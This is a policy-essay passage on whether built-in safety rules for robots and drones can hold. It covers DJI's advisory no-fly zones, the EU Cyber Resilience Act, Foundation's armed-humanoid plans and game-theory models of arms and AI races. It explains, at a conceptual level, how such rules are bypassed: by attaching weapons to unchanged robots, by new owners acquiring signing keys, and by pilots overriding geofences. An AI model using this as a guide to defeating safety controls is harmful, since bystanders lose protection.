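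DJI argued that circumstances had changed since 2013, when consumer drones were new and few formal rules existed. It said that regulators now published their own maps and enforced their own rules, and that Remote ID, a system that lets authorities identify a drone in flight, made offenders easier to catch. The company also cited the principle that the operator is ultimately responsible for a flight.

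Critics doubted that pilots would meet this responsibility. The Droning Company's *DJI Removes No-Fly Zones* (2025) pointed out that a pilot could bypass the new warning, and that a DJI drone flying without authorisation had just hit a firefighting aircraft. PetaPixel's *DJI Gets Rid of No-Fly Zones, Users Expected to Fly Safely* (2025) described the timing as surprising, because drones were interfering with the response to the Los Angeles wildfires and DJI faced a possible ban in the United States.

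DJI replied, in a statement Newsshooter quoted, that the system had "always been an educational – not an enforcement – tool" and that the company had not removed it. The first claim is hard to reconcile with a drone that would not enter a restricted zone, whatever DJI intended. The second is true of the maps and alerts, but the alerts no longer stop pilots from flying into restricted zones.

The collision is weaker evidence than the critics suggested, because it happened on 9 January, four days before the American update, and the old system had not prevented it. DJI also had a fair point about responsibility, since a private company's map might block a pilot who had official permission to fly. Its argument about Remote ID is a less convincing reason to drop the block, because identification helps the authorities find a pilot who has broken the rules, while a block can stop a careless pilot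 from breaking them.

DJI called the original system voluntary and remained free to withdraw it. It strengthened the rule with a software update in 2015 and made it advisory with another in 2025. Owners had no say in the 2025 decision, although each had to accept the new maps by pressing "Update" in the app. DJI had come to think that the rule was no longer its responsibility, and nothing in the case suggests bad faith or pressure from a government.

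### Why a rule that nobody can change is dangerous

A maker could prevent a repeat of the DJI case by putting the rule in read-only memory, or by destroying its secret key after the last update. Neither the maker nor a state that gave it orders could then change the rule in robots already sold without replacing their parts.

Nobody could correct the rule either, so a mistake such as the ban on cutting bananas would last as long as the robot.

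Security flaws are a more serious problem. If an intruder finds a way past the check in a million identical robots, and the maker has given up the means to repair them, they all stay vulnerable. Locking out the maker can therefore make the rule easier for an intruder to defeat, increasingly so as the robots age.

For this reason, lawmakers have started to require makers to keep the ability to repair their products. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/2847* (2024), known as the Cyber Resilience Act, covers most products with software that connect to a network or another device. It requires makers to ensure, where applicable, that security updates can fix vulnerabilities. Makers must provide this support for at least five years, unless people are likely to use the product for less time, and must keep each security update available for at least ten years.

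According to The Brussels Times' *EU mandates rapid disclosure of cyber vulnerabilities in digital products* (2026), since 11 September 2026 makers have had to report serious incidents and flaws that attackers are exploiting, with a first warning due within 24 hours. The main obligations do not apply until 11 December 2027. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard (2026) notes that products already on the market by then are generally exempt from them unless someone substantially modifies the product later. A robot sold in late 2026 could therefore be permanently exempt from the update duty.

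The Act allows some permanent limits. Its update duty covers cybersecurity weaknesses, so it does not rule out a spring that physically limits an arm's force. Even the unalterable start-up program in a phone may be acceptable, since the duty depends on an assessment of the product's risks. Putting a whole vision model and its safety rules in sealed memory would be much harder to defend, because a program that large is likely to contain flaws that need fixing.

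The Act also requires makers, where technically feasible, to deliver security updates separately from updates that change what a product does. An owner could then accept a security fix without accepting a change like DJI's. But the maker still signs both kinds of update, and the requirement doesn't stop it from weakening a safety rule. Owners have some power too, because the Act lets them opt out of automatic security updates, including one that fixes a flaw in the rule's protection.

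Engineers could narrow the conflict by designing a robot to accept only updates that make a rule stricter. This is simple for a force limit, because a short program in read-only memory can check that the new number is no higher than the old one. But the program would also block a legitimate correction if the original limit turned out to be too low for the robot's work. A rule in ordinary language is harder to check. Software would have to interpret a new definition of "human" to determine whether it protects more people than the old one, and that software would also need updates.

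None of these European duties protects a rule in a military robot, because the Act exempts products developed or modified exclusively for national security or defence. An army could order a robot with a sealed rule, a replaceable rule or no rule without breaking this law.

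## Building an armed robot without the rule

Someone can build an armed robot without defeating the lock on its software. They can attach a weapon to a general-purpose robot, which bypasses the rule without removing it, or they can design a robot for combat from the start and leave the rule out.

### Why an add-on weapon bypasses the rule

The software of a four-legged robot keeps it balanced, moves its legs and steers it around obstacles. If somebody mounts equipment on its back, the software has to adjust for the extra weight but not for what the equipment does, so the robot can carry a gun in the same way as a camera of the same weight. If the weapon has its own controls, the robot never issues a command to fire that a safety controller or a veto module could block. Every signature check still succeeds because the software is unchanged.

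In 2016, Dallas police used a robot to detonate explosives during a standoff with a sniper, becoming the first police to kill a suspect with a robot, as Har and Lauer (2022) reported in *San Francisco police approved to deploy ‘killer robots’*. The officers made the decision, and the robot carried the explosives into place. A rule against injuring people could have stopped it only if the robot could tell explosives from any other load. The police acted while the standoff was going on, so they can't have needed a long development programme.

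Makers could narrow this gap by building robots that reject any attachment without the maker's digital signature, just as they reject unsigned software. That would stop a buyer from plugging an unapproved device into the robot's power and data connections. It would do little about a device that needs neither, such as the bomb disguised as a cake. A camera and a vision model might also recognise a rifle in plain view, though with some false alarms over drills and camera tripods.

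Humanoid robots are a partial exception because they have hands. Mike LeBlanc, a former US Marine who co-founded Foundation, told CBN in *Could Robot Warriors Save Lives?* that the company's humanoids would "pick up an M4", a standard army rifle, and stand behind heavy machine guns. Such a robot needs no gun mount or other modification. But it has to aim the rifle with its own arm and pull the trigger with its own finger, so the command to fire passes through software that could contain a rule. In that respect, a humanoid is easier to restrain than a robot dog with a gun on its back. The advantage is smaller if a remote operator moves the arms, because the rule would then have to be applied to the operator's movements, and there is no advantage if the maker wants the robot to shoot.

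### Foundation's Phantom

Foundation first pitched its humanoid robots for factories and warehouses, then turned towards defence during 2025, according to Focal News' *SoMa Robotics Startup Pivots from Factories to Battlefields* (2026). A former employee said at least two people quit over the change.

The robot has an even longer civilian history. Boardwalk Robotics, a small Florida company, grew out of a non-profit research institute, the Institute for Human and Machine Cognition (IHMC), and turned the institute's work into products for industrial buyers. In August 2024 it unveiled a humanoid called Alex. Foundation bought Boardwalk that December and renamed the robot the Phantom MK-1, according to *Eric Trump's $24 Million Pentagon Robot Has a Secret*, an article in The Leah Files, a newsletter openly hostile to Foundation. CNBC's reporting supports the claim that the Phantom is based on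 Alex.

This history makes it harder to separate general-purpose robots from combat designs. If Boardwalk had built a rule against injuring people into Alex and locked it with a digital signature, Foundation would presumably have acquired the signing key along with the engineers and the technology. As the robot's lawful maker, Foundation could then have removed the rule without hacking the robot. A change of owner can therefore remove a safety rule, just as a change of mind at DJI ended its no-fly zones.

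Foundation's leaders have spoken openly about arming robots. Pathak argued in 2025 that an unarmed robot entering a building would not draw out the enemy: "So you have to be first body and deadly." Tangermann quoted him in *These Robot Soldiers Are Getting Downright Terrifying* (2026), but thought the MK-1 unlikely to be ready to hold a gun soon. Marcus's *Robot soldiers are being built in America to fight tomorrow's wars* reports that Pathak told The Independent he would build armed robots "tomorrow" if the US military asked. He also told WIRED that the company was exploring "kinetic things", meaning weapons. Humanoid.guide's *Foundation Robotics tests Phantom for military humanoid roles* says the next model, the MK-2, is to have wrists intended to help it fire weapons. In July 2026 the company said that humanoids might become weapons by 2027, Euronews reported in *When could humanoid robots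 go to war?* (2026).

These are plans from people trying to raise money, so they are poor evidence that an armed Phantom will work or arrive on time, though they are good evidence that Foundation would not want a First Law in its robots. Marcus also describes the company's aim as robots that could one day use force if their human commanders approved it, so the plan may not be for an autonomous weapon system.

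#### What happened in Ukraine

Foundation's best-known achievement, sending humanoid robots to Ukraine, may not have happened. The company told *Time* that it had delivered two Phantoms there in February 2026, and UNITED24 Media's *Humanoid Robot Soldiers Have Arrived in Ukraine* treated this as one of the first battlefield evaluations of a humanoid soldier. The company said the robots were unarmed and were tested for logistics. Pathak told CNBC that the trials had proved the MK-1 could collect supplies in places where soldiers now risk their lives, although it lacked waterproofing and enough battery life, according to The Next Web's *A startup with Eric Trump as adviser is testing humanoid robots*.

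Focal News reported a different account. Craig Smith, a journalist who travelled with the team, said the robots never crossed the border. Brave1, the Ukrainian government's defence technology initiative, said no demonstrations had taken place. LeBlanc then wrote that he "didn't mean to suggest we'd actually delivered a demo". Focal News is a small local outlet, but statements from a witness, the supposed host and the company's co-founder are strong grounds for doubt, and the earlier stories trace back to the company. The safest reading is that Foundation sent two unarmed robots towards Ukraine and has not shown that they did anything there.

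#### One contract or several

The $24 million that Foundation reportedly has from the Pentagon is also less firm than it sounds. Fox Business' *Eric Trump-backed robot startup lands $24M Pentagon deal to compete with China* presented it in April 2026 as a single new contract. So did a September *Wall Street Journal* story, which the Hindustan Times carried as *Forget Robot Workers, This Company Wants to Build Soldiers*.

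The supposed single award is several contracts. eWeek's *San Francisco Startup Pitches Armed Humanoid Robots to Trump Administration* (2026) reported in February that the company had secured at least $18 million, two months before the supposed date of that award. The Next Web's *A startup with a bankrupt fintech CEO and a president’s son* describes a set of research agreements, some of them inherited from Boardwalk, including an Air Force award of about $1.8 million. Attack of the Fanboy's *What is the humanoid robot startup backed by Eric Trump?* reports that a person with knowledge of the purchase told CNBC the contracts had originated with Boardwalk.

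The $24 million total is also doubtful. Focal News reports that federal spending records show no contract for that amount with Foundation, and only four contracts held by Boardwalk, worth a combined $3.22 million. That leaves nearly $21 million without a clear source.

#### How close the Phantom is to combat

Pathak said in September that Foundation had deployed about ten robots and leased them for $100,000 a year each. Because it leases its robots, Foundation still owns them, as the fictional U.S. Robots does, and would be in a good position to keep a safety rule in them if it wanted one.

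In November the *Financial Times* reported talks with Israel's army over at least 1,000 Phantoms to clear and patrol tunnels under Gaza, and to fight at close quarters if needed. Freedom Bunker's *“Skynet-Like” Terminator Walks Hamas Tunnels* (2026) repeats the story but notes that no purchase has been confirmed. At the quoted lease price, 1,000 robots would cost $100 million a year. Foundation's factory can make 300 to 500 a year, so building 1,000 would take two to just over three years.

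The company may not last that long. It missed its payroll on 30 October, and its employees then lost their health cover, according to Mint's *After missing salary, employees at Indian-origin CEO's robotic soldier startup*. But Pathak told staff that the shortage was a matter of timing and that an investment was coming.

In July, a Phantom MK-1 robot failed to finish loading mortar shells in 15 minutes during a journalist's visit. Giuseppe Loianno, who runs a robotics laboratory at the University of California, Berkeley, told Focal News that the technology was "a decade or even more" behind what the market expected. The roboticist Pralad Vadakkepat pointed out in Defense Mirror's *American Humanoid Robots to Battle Russian Soldiers on Ukrainian Frontline* that a humanoid depends on about 20 motors, which must all work flawlessly. If one fails, the humanoid may fall over, whereas a wheeled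 vehicle with a failed motor stops where it is.

Scott Patterson, a Marine veteran who runs a robotics company, watched the mortar video and said, "You don't need a humanoid robot for that. You just make an auto turret." His remark makes an army of armed humanoids look unlikely in the near future. But it also means that the unreliability of humanoids is little comfort, because a builder who wants a machine that shoots can choose a much simpler one.

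### What armies are building

The US Army is still finding out what humanoids can do. Its xTechHumanoid competition drew 103 written proposals, and nine of the ten finalists demonstrated their technology at a Marine Corps base in Virginia on 9 and 10 September 2026. *How Robotics Competition Champions are Shaping the Future of Military Tech*, which Kent wrote for the Army, reports that the Army chose five winners. *US Army competition explores military uses for humanoid robots* (Terrill, 2026) covered the results in October, and its summary said that the machines were "still a long way off from mass-producing Terminators".

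The only complete humanoid among the winners was IHMC's Alex, which shares its name and origins with the robot that became the Phantom. Alex has ballistic protection and combines AI with human control. The other winners were a power system, a mobile generator, fingertip sensors, and software that translates a commander's intent into actions for a robot. Kent mentions no weapon on any of them.

The mix of winners shows a problem with any law that requires "the robot maker" to build in a rule. An army can buy the body from one company, the fingers from another and the command software from a third, then assemble the robot itself. The firm that makes fingertip sensors cannot build in a rule about whom the robot may injure. The command software could contain one, but the army would write the software's specification and could leave the rule out.

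Ukraine uses ground robots far more than humanoids. Its forces used them in more than 7,000 operations in January 2026, or at least 225 a day, according to Brave1 figures cited in eWeek's *Humanoid Military Robots Deployed to Ukraine for Battlefield Testing*. These robots are mostly low vehicles, not walking machines, and most of the missions were logistical. The figure is a count of missions, not of armed robots, and it comes from an organisation whose job is to promote the technology. Ukraine also says that Russian soldiers have surrendered to ground robots, but 404 Media's *Ukraine Says Russians Are Surrendering to Robots* says it is unclear whether replacing infantry with such machines would change a war of attrition with heavy losses on both sides.

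A supply robot could do most of its work under a rule against injuring people, because carrying food, batteries or a wounded soldier doesn't involve attacking anyone. Ammunition is a harder case, since a robot able to recognize its load would know what the ammunition was for, even though it would not fire it. The same vehicle can also carry a gun on its next trip, so an army with a fleet of supply robots could easily add weapons and would have little reason to buy robots that refused to carry them.

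The best evidence on China is the September 2026 Reuters investigation that also reported the change of tone in *PLA Daily*. Reuters reviewed more than 100 Chinese records and found no armed humanoid in an operational military unit, though public records cannot rule out a secret programme. Pathak justifies arming American robots by saying that China and Russia are developing military humanoids, but Reuters' finding suggests that, in China at least, research and planning are ahead of deployment. His argument is stronger for four-legged robots with weapons on their backs, which he also mentions and which are simpler to build.

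Reuters also cited an estimate that Chinese makers shipped about 95% of the world's humanoids in 2025. This matters more for add-on weapons than for combat designs, because nearly every humanoid someone could buy and arm comes from companies under one government. The claim that nobody can impose a rule on every builder is therefore weaker for humanoids than for robots in general. If Beijing required its makers to build in a rule, it would reach most of the world's new humanoids. If every other country required one and China did not, the rule would reach only about 5%, plus any Chinese robots changed for export.

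The estimate covers a single year in a young market, and the share may fall because the United States banned most imports of new humanoid models in July 2026 to build up its own industry. Beijing's authority over makers also would not oblige it to bind its own army. Even a complete monopoly on humanoids would leave out drones, wheeled vehicles and gun turrets, which make up nearly all the armed robots in use. A person operates most of these remotely, so a built-in First Law would have to overrule that person, which is a different task from stopping a machine that acts alone.

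### Armed groups and lone builders

The clearest precedent outside governments is Islamic State, whose fighters dropped small explosives from commercially sold drones in Iraq and Syria in 2016 and 2017. They could buy an aircraft that already flew well and add a weapon to it, so they did not need to design one. There is much less evidence on armed groups and individuals who use ground robots, too little to estimate reliably how many could build one or what it would cost them.

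The prices of finished robots give a rough idea of the obstacle. Leasing a Phantom costs $100,000 a year, more than most individuals can afford, and the company would know who had it. Foundation's long-term goal is to make a robot for less than $20,000. If any company reaches that price and sells to the public, cost will be a much smaller barrier than it is now. Designing a robot for combat will still take skill, because even well-funded companies have not yet solved walking and aiming together. Adding a weapon to an existing robot takes less skill, since its maker has already solved the walking. A lone attacker may also have no use for a robot if an ordinary weapon is cheaper and more dependable.

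### Which builders a compulsory rule could have stopped

Foundation is the easiest of these builders to enforce a law against. It is an American company with a known address and a product that inspectors could examine, and it is small and short of cash, so a modest penalty would hurt. If Congress had required every humanoid to contain a hardwired rule against injuring people, with no exceptions, Foundation could not lawfully have planned the robot it describes. The obstacle is that Foundation's intended customer is the government that would have to pass the law. Several leading robot makers had voluntarily promised in 2022 not to weaponise their robots, but that did not stop Foundation, which entered the market they had left open.

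A compulsory rule would have had less effect on the Dallas police. The law could have covered their robot, but a rule built into it would have failed because the robot could not identify its load. A ban on arming civilian robots could have worked better because it applies to the officers, who knew what the robot was carrying.

No ordinary domestic law would have stopped the armies of the United States, China or Ukraine from building armed robots without the rule, because each government decides which rules its own forces must follow. Ukraine also shows how hard it would be for a state to accept such a rule alone while being invaded.

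Islamic State would have ignored any law about robots, but a built-in rule might have hindered it more than it would hinder an army, because the group bought its drones from a shop. A limit in the firmware reaches every buyer, including those who recognise no government. The firmware would not have detected a grenade attached to a drone, but a no-fly zone programmed around a city could have grounded drones that came near. Some fighters would have found a way around the limit, but others would have lacked the skill or time.

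A compulsory rule is therefore most useful against people who depend on ready-made robots. It is least useful against those who can design their own or order them from a willing maker, including states and any company that a state is prepared to pay.

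## The incentive to leave the rule out

A state or company will usually build robots without a safety rule only if it expects to gain. What it gains often depends on its rivals, because both sides may benefit from keeping a rule that either would be foolish to keep alone. In game theory, the mathematical study of choices that affect one another, the simplest form of this problem is the *prisoner's dilemma*.

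### Two states and one rule

Suppose two hostile states must each decide whether to build a rule against injuring people into their armies' robots. Suppose also that each state that adopts the rule makes both states safer, which is worth 3 to each, but loses military strength worth 4 to itself.

| | B adopts | B refuses |
|---|---|---|
| A adopts | A gets 2, B gets 2 | A gets −1, B gets 3 |
| A refuses | A gets 3, B gets −1 | A gets 0, B gets 0 |

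If B adopts the rule, A gets 3 by refusing and only 2 by adopting. If B refuses, A gets 0 by refusing and −1 by adopting. So whatever B does, A does better by refusing, and the same is true for B. Both therefore refuse and get 0, although each would get 2 if both adopted the rule.

In *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving*, the American economist Thomas Schelling (1973) listed the conditions that create the dilemma. Each player has a choice that is better whatever the other does, and a fixed preference about what the other does. These preferences conflict, since each state wants to refuse the rule but wants its rival to adopt it. The last condition is that both do better if both adopt the rule than if both refuse it.

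The dilemma depends on how much strength a state loses by adopting the rule. If that loss were 2, each state would gain 1 overall by adopting the rule alone, and they would need no treaty. If it were 7, both states would be worse off even if both adopted the rule, so they would have no reason to sign one.

### Schelling's minimum coalition

Many states can build robots, so a two-player game leaves out part of the problem. Schelling extended the dilemma to any number of players, starting with an example from ice hockey. After a stick injured the brain of Teddy Green, a Boston player, *Newsweek* reported that many players still thought a helmet would put them at a disadvantage. One admitted that going without was foolish but said he did it "because the other guys don't". He expected that everyone would wear one, and nobody would mind, if the league required it. Another player, Don Awrey, vowed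 to start wearing a helmet whatever anybody said, but Schelling noted that he did not.

In the many-player version, all players face the same choice. Each does better by refusing the rule, whatever the others do, but benefits as more of the others adopt it. The *minimum coalition* is the smallest group that gains by adopting the rule even if everyone else refuses it.

This example has ten states and again uses invented numbers. Each state that adopts the rule gives every state, including itself, a benefit of 1 and loses 4. Adopting the rule alone changes a state's payoff by 1 − 4 = −3, so none adopts it. If m states adopt it, each adopter gets m − 4, while each refuser gets m because it has the benefits without the loss.

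| States that adopt | Each adopter gets | Each refuser gets |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | −3 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 4 |
| 5 | 1 | 5 |
| 6 | 2 | 6 |
| 10 | 6 | – |

The minimum coalition is five. Even if half the states refuse a rule, the states that adopt it are better off than they would be with no rule, so a rule can be useful without everybody having it.

But a state can gain from a coalition and still want to leave it. Any of the five could drop the rule and get 4 instead of 1, and the remaining four would then get nothing. Whatever the coalition's size, a state gets 3 more by refusing the rule than by adopting it, so a penalty above 3 on refusers would make adopting the better choice. A government can impose such a penalty on companies in its territory, but nobody has comparable power over governments.

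A reward above 3 would work as well as a penalty. *The IAEA Solution*, a model of technology races from the Centre for the Governance of AI, describes a bargain of this kind, in which a state that is behind agrees not to pursue one sort of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. Under some conditions, neither side gains by breaking the deal.

Schelling pointed out that a coalition can also be too large. If six of the ten states commit to the rule, the other four get 6 each by refusing. If all four joined, they would each get 10 − 4 = 6, so they would gain nothing by joining, even if they decided together. The six could threaten to drop the rule unless the others joined, but the threat works only if they can drop it. States that had built the rule permanently into their robots would have given up that bargaining power, at least until they built new robots.

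#### When refusers also do harm

The example so far assumes that refusers neither help nor hurt the adopters, but an enemy's robots would hurt them. Suppose that each refuser also reduces every adopter's payoff by 0.5. With m adopters there are 10 − m refusers, so each adopter gets m − 4 − 0.5 × (10 − m), or 1.5m − 9. Six adopters now only break even, and the minimum coalition rises to seven. A state that adopts the rule alone loses 7.5 instead of 3.

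Schelling compared a lighthouse with whaling to show why the number of outsiders can matter. Shipowners who split the cost of a lighthouse gain from it however many others use the light for free. Whalers who limit their catch may gain nothing if enough others hunt without limit. A rule in care robots resembles the lighthouse, and a rule in infantry robots is more like the limit on whaling. If each refuser reduces each adopter's benefit by 0.5, ten adopters still gain a little with eleven refusers but nothing with twelve.

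Companies can face the whalers' problem too. As more whalers hold back, more whales are left for one who doesn't. Similarly, as more robot makers turn down weapons work, a maker that accepts it, such as Foundation, has less competition.

Alliances can change the outcome even if the payoffs stay the same. Suppose the ten states form two blocs of five, and each bloc makes a single decision for all its members. If refusers do no harm, a bloc that adopts the rule gains 5 − 4 = 1 for each member, whatever the other bloc does. Both blocs therefore adopt the rule, and the dilemma no longer arises.

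If each refuser lowers each adopter's payoff by 0.5, a bloc that adopts alone gets −1.5 per member and would do better to refuse. But if the other bloc adopts, a bloc gets 6 per member by adopting too and 5 by refusing. Each bloc therefore does best by doing what the other does. Game theorists call this a *stag hunt*, after hunters who can catch a stag together but will each settle for a hare if they doubt the others. Two blocs in a stag hunt need no penalty to keep an agreement, but each must be confident that the other will keep it.

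*GT-HarmBench* (2026), a test of how AI models behave in game-theory scenarios, treats a negotiation over autonomous strike drones as a prisoner's dilemma and the adoption of safe practices as a stag hunt. A built-in safety rule for robots could create either situation. The drone case is invented, and its writers chose payoffs that make it a prisoner's dilemma, so it isn't evidence that real states face one.

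It is hard for each bloc to be confident that the others' robots have the rule if nobody can see whether it is there. Schelling noted that people can reveal or conceal some choices, such as carrying a loaded gun. A robot without the rule may look exactly like one that has it, as in "Little Lost Robot", so each bloc would have to let outsiders examine its robots' software.

He also observed that people may judge an action differently when it is compulsory. A hockey player who chose to wear a helmet might look timid, but nobody thought a baseball player timid for wearing the batting helmet his league required. Officers who would be embarrassed to ask for restraints on their own robots might accept the same restraints if a shared standard required them.

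None of these difficulties arises if the rule places only a small burden on its adopter. If that burden is less than 1 in the original ten-state example, each state gains by adopting the rule alone, so there is no dilemma. A cap on the force of a factory robot's arm may be such a rule, because an employer loses little speed and avoids injuries to its own workers.

### How a race puts pressure on safety

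Schelling's players make one yes-or-no choice, but each side in a technology race also decides how much safety to give up in order to finish sooner. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams competing to build the first powerful AI, and suggests the model could apply to other technologies with a large prize for finishing first.

Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum, μ. It then chooses a safety level from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, its AI works with probability 0.7 and causes a disaster with probability 0.3.

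A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI works, where e measures hostility. At e = 0 a team does not care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose n teams choose their safety levels knowing nothing about anyone's capability, including their own. If a team lowers its safety level s slightly, its chance of winning rises by the reduction divided by μ, and beating a rival is worth s × e. But the team also adds risk in the one case in n where it would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance when s = μ/(e × n), so the probability of disaster is 1 − μ/(e × n), or zero if μ is at least e × n.

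The table applies Armstrong and colleagues' formulas to races in which μ is 2.

| Race | Teams know no capabilities | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 teams, e = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More hostility between teams never lowers the risk of disaster and usually raises it, because teams give up more safety to stop a rival from winning. More teams usually raise the risk too, except when each team knows only its own capability and capability counts for much more than risk-taking. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is unlikely to beat many others. For example, when the relative importance of capability (μ) is 4 and hostility (e) is 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the probability of disaster from 4.7% to 4.0%.

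The researchers were surprised to find that, in their model, the race is always safest when teams know neither their own capability nor their rivals', because a leader who can see a rival close behind cuts back on safety to stay ahead. Whether it is more dangerous for teams to know everyone's capability or only their own depends on how hostile they are to each other and how much capability matters.

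Armed robots fit this model only loosely. An army can still build a robot soldier after its rival has one, so the first to finish does not take everything, and the pressure to cut safety is weaker than in the model. But the reason for caution is weaker too, because a robot without the rule injures the people near it, who may be the other side's soldiers or civilians, rather than bringing disaster on every competitor at once.

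#### States racing for a military technology

*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2024) is closer to the robot case because it models states competing to use a dangerous new military technology. In the model, races are usually more dangerous when a small lead makes victory much more likely.

Emery-Xu and colleagues' result on information is less gloomy than Armstrong's. States that learn about each other's capabilities may discover that they are far apart, in which case they compete less, or close, in which case they cut safety drastically. On balance, they found it safer for all capabilities to be public than for each state to know only its own, except where a small lead is highly decisive. They also found that a race is more dangerous when the eventual loser has more effect on safety. This seems likely to apply to armed robots,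 since a badly made robot can shoot bystanders even if its army is losing.

#### When self-interest favours restraint

Newer models let competitors respond to one another over time. In September 2026, after the heads of several AI companies had called for slower development, Fudenberg and Koh asked in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* when two profit-seeking firms would slow down without a government forcing them to. In their model, each firm can speed up or pause at any moment, while safety research advances at a fixed rate. If the leading firm gets ahead of the safety research, a disaster that would permanently end both firms' profits becomes possible.

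If the risk of disaster is low, the firms race. At moderate risk, both racing and mutual restraint are stable, so the result depends on what each firm expects the other to do. At high risk, constant racing is no longer stable, because the leader gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival never does.

In one of their examples of moderate risk, two firms that start level would each get a payoff of 0.400 if both paced themselves and 0.345 if both raced. But if a firm with a small lead slows down while its rival races, it gets 0.340, slightly less than the 0.345 it would get by racing too. It therefore races, and both firms miss the better result.

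Fudenberg and Koh also found that hidden progress makes restraint harder to sustain, because a firm that breaks the agreement can build a lead before its rival notices. This is compatible with Armstrong's finding about information, which concerns what teams know about their rivals' capabilities. That knowledge can frighten teams into cutting safety, whereas knowing whether a rival is keeping an agreement lets a firm respond if it isn't. For a robot rule, this suggests that inspectors should check whether the rule is in place and need not publish how good each army's robots are.

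Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, studied a simpler choice, in which two states either race towards superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) or pause. They assumed that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. If states consider losing control of the AI bad enough compared with the value of winning, both pause out of self-interest. If they consider it much less serious, both race, especially when they are nearly level. In between, the result can be a stag hunt, where each state does best to pause only if the other does, or a lopsided case where the leader pauses while the state behind races in the hope of overtaking it.

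This preprint has not been peer reviewed, and two of its seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which published a call for a ban on developing superintelligence. Its logic doesn't depend on who wrote it, but its claim that governments increasingly see the danger needs independent support.

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) reaches a more pessimistic conclusion. It sets a state's payoff equal to its own AI capability minus some multiple of its rival's, so a state that pauses alone always loses. As written, the formula has no term for safety, so fear of a disaster cannot restrain any state in the model. The paper therefore differs from Roussel and colleagues mostly in what it assumes states care about.

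Armed robots are probably nearer the low-risk end, where these models predict racing. A faulty robot soldier could kill many people, but it would not end the profits of both its maker and its maker's rival, as the disaster does in Fudenberg and Koh's model. Self-interest may therefore restrain makers of armed robots less than developers of superintelligence, although a single robot is much less dangerous.

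The number of players is another reason for doubt. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), another two-player model, acknowledges that the real AI race may include private companies and smaller states. Many more builders can arm a robot than train a leading AI model, so two-player results apply even less well to robots.

### Is there a race at all?

All these models assume a race. In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021), Paul Scharre argued that military competition in AI was not an arms race in the usual sense. He used the political scientist Michael Wallace's definition of an arms race as abnormal growth in military spending driven by rivalry between comparable powers. Spending normally grew 4 to 5% a year, but in an arms race its growth exceeded 10% and could reach 25%. Scharre cited an estimate that the US Department of Defense spent $5 billion on AI research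 and development in 2020, about 0.7% of its budget.

The figure is now six years old. In an undated interview with Luisa Rodriguez, Scharre put the share at roughly 1% and described an "adoption competition", in which the advantage goes to whichever military learns to use AI well. Chatham House (2026), a London think tank, reports that investment in AI with both civilian and defence uses is accelerating worldwide, and so is its deployment. This weakens any argument that rests on low spending, though it doesn't establish an arms race by Wallace's test.

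A small share of the budget is not strong evidence about robots. If military AI spending doubled from 0.7% of the budget, the total would rise by less than 1%. Arming a robot can also be cheap, as Islamic State showed with shop-bought drones. A state might be under strong pressure to match a rival's robots without spending enough to meet the definition.

Scharre thought the pressure was real and called it a *security dilemma*, in which the steps one state takes to protect itself make others less safe. He quoted Robert Work, then US deputy secretary of defense, who asked in 2016 how the US would respond if rivals adopted "Terminators" that made decisions faster, "even if they're bad". Each side might automate more to keep up, until people had little control over the fighting and no side had gained an advantage. Scharre compared this with high-speed trading, which has contributed to sudden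 market crashes. Financial regulators can halt trading for everyone at once, but no comparable authority can stop armies from fighting.

States can also react to a race that doesn't exist. CNAS (2019), the Washington think tank where Scharre works, warned that belief in a race could lead every country to deploy unsafe AI. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2022) gives the example of the American scientists who hurried to build an atomic bomb because they wrongly thought they were racing Nazi Germany. The Soviet Union then stole secrets from their work, which helped it build its own bomb sooner.

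Pathak has warned about Chinese military humanoids, though Reuters found none that were armed and in service. His warnings could lead to the same mistake. If American officials believed him and ordered armed humanoids, Chinese officials would have a real programme to respond to. The models assume that players either know how much progress the other side has made or don't. They leave out companies that may have reason to exaggerate that progress because they have something to sell.

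The Bennett School's *The AI Arms Race and economic security* (2026) objects more broadly that the phrase "arms race" presents AI as a contest one country can win only if another loses, when the technology can also make many countries richer. This applies to general-purpose robots in particular, because most buyers of a warehouse humanoid are not trying to defeat anyone and would probably want it to have a safety rule.

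### Limits that armies want for their own sake

The other doubtful assumption is that safety always makes an army weaker. A weapon that attacks the wrong target wastes ammunition, gives away its position and may kill people on its own side. Scharre wrote that militaries want systems they can trust and control, and often accept heavier or less convenient equipment because it is more robust.

An army would therefore build in some rules without any treaty, such as not firing on its own soldiers or not firing without authorisation. In the ten-state example, these are rules that cost less than 1, and they may even leave the army better off. Asimov's First Law is at the other extreme, because a weapon that cannot injure anyone has lost its purpose. A rule to spare enemy civilians is between the two. It can help an army stay within the law and keep its allies, but it puts the army at a disadvantage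 when enemy fighters hide among civilians.

The size of the dilemma therefore depends on the rule. Armies would probably reject the First Law but accept a rule against firing on their own side. But the rules armies want most mainly protect their own forces, and give much less protection to the people on the other side, who are in more danger from the robot.

Militaries that want reliable weapons may also fail to get them. They tolerate more accidents than most employers. Scharre reports that accidents killed over 5,000 US service members between 2006 and 2020, nearly a third of all deaths in the forces. He also describes the V-22 Osprey, which takes off like a helicopter and flies like a plane. Its developers ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous airflow effect, and that effect later caused a crash that killed 19 people.

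Scharre uses the Osprey aircraft to show how a race could lead armies to cut corners, but the aircraft's programme manager blamed a funding deadline, not a foreign rival. An army can therefore neglect safety without a race, and an agreement among states to slow down would not remove the pressure of funding deadlines. Even with an agreement, an army would have to test each robot's rule under realistic conditions, because an untested rule against firing on the army's own soldiers could fail the first time the robot mistook one for an enemy.

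## What companies did with their own limits on weapons use

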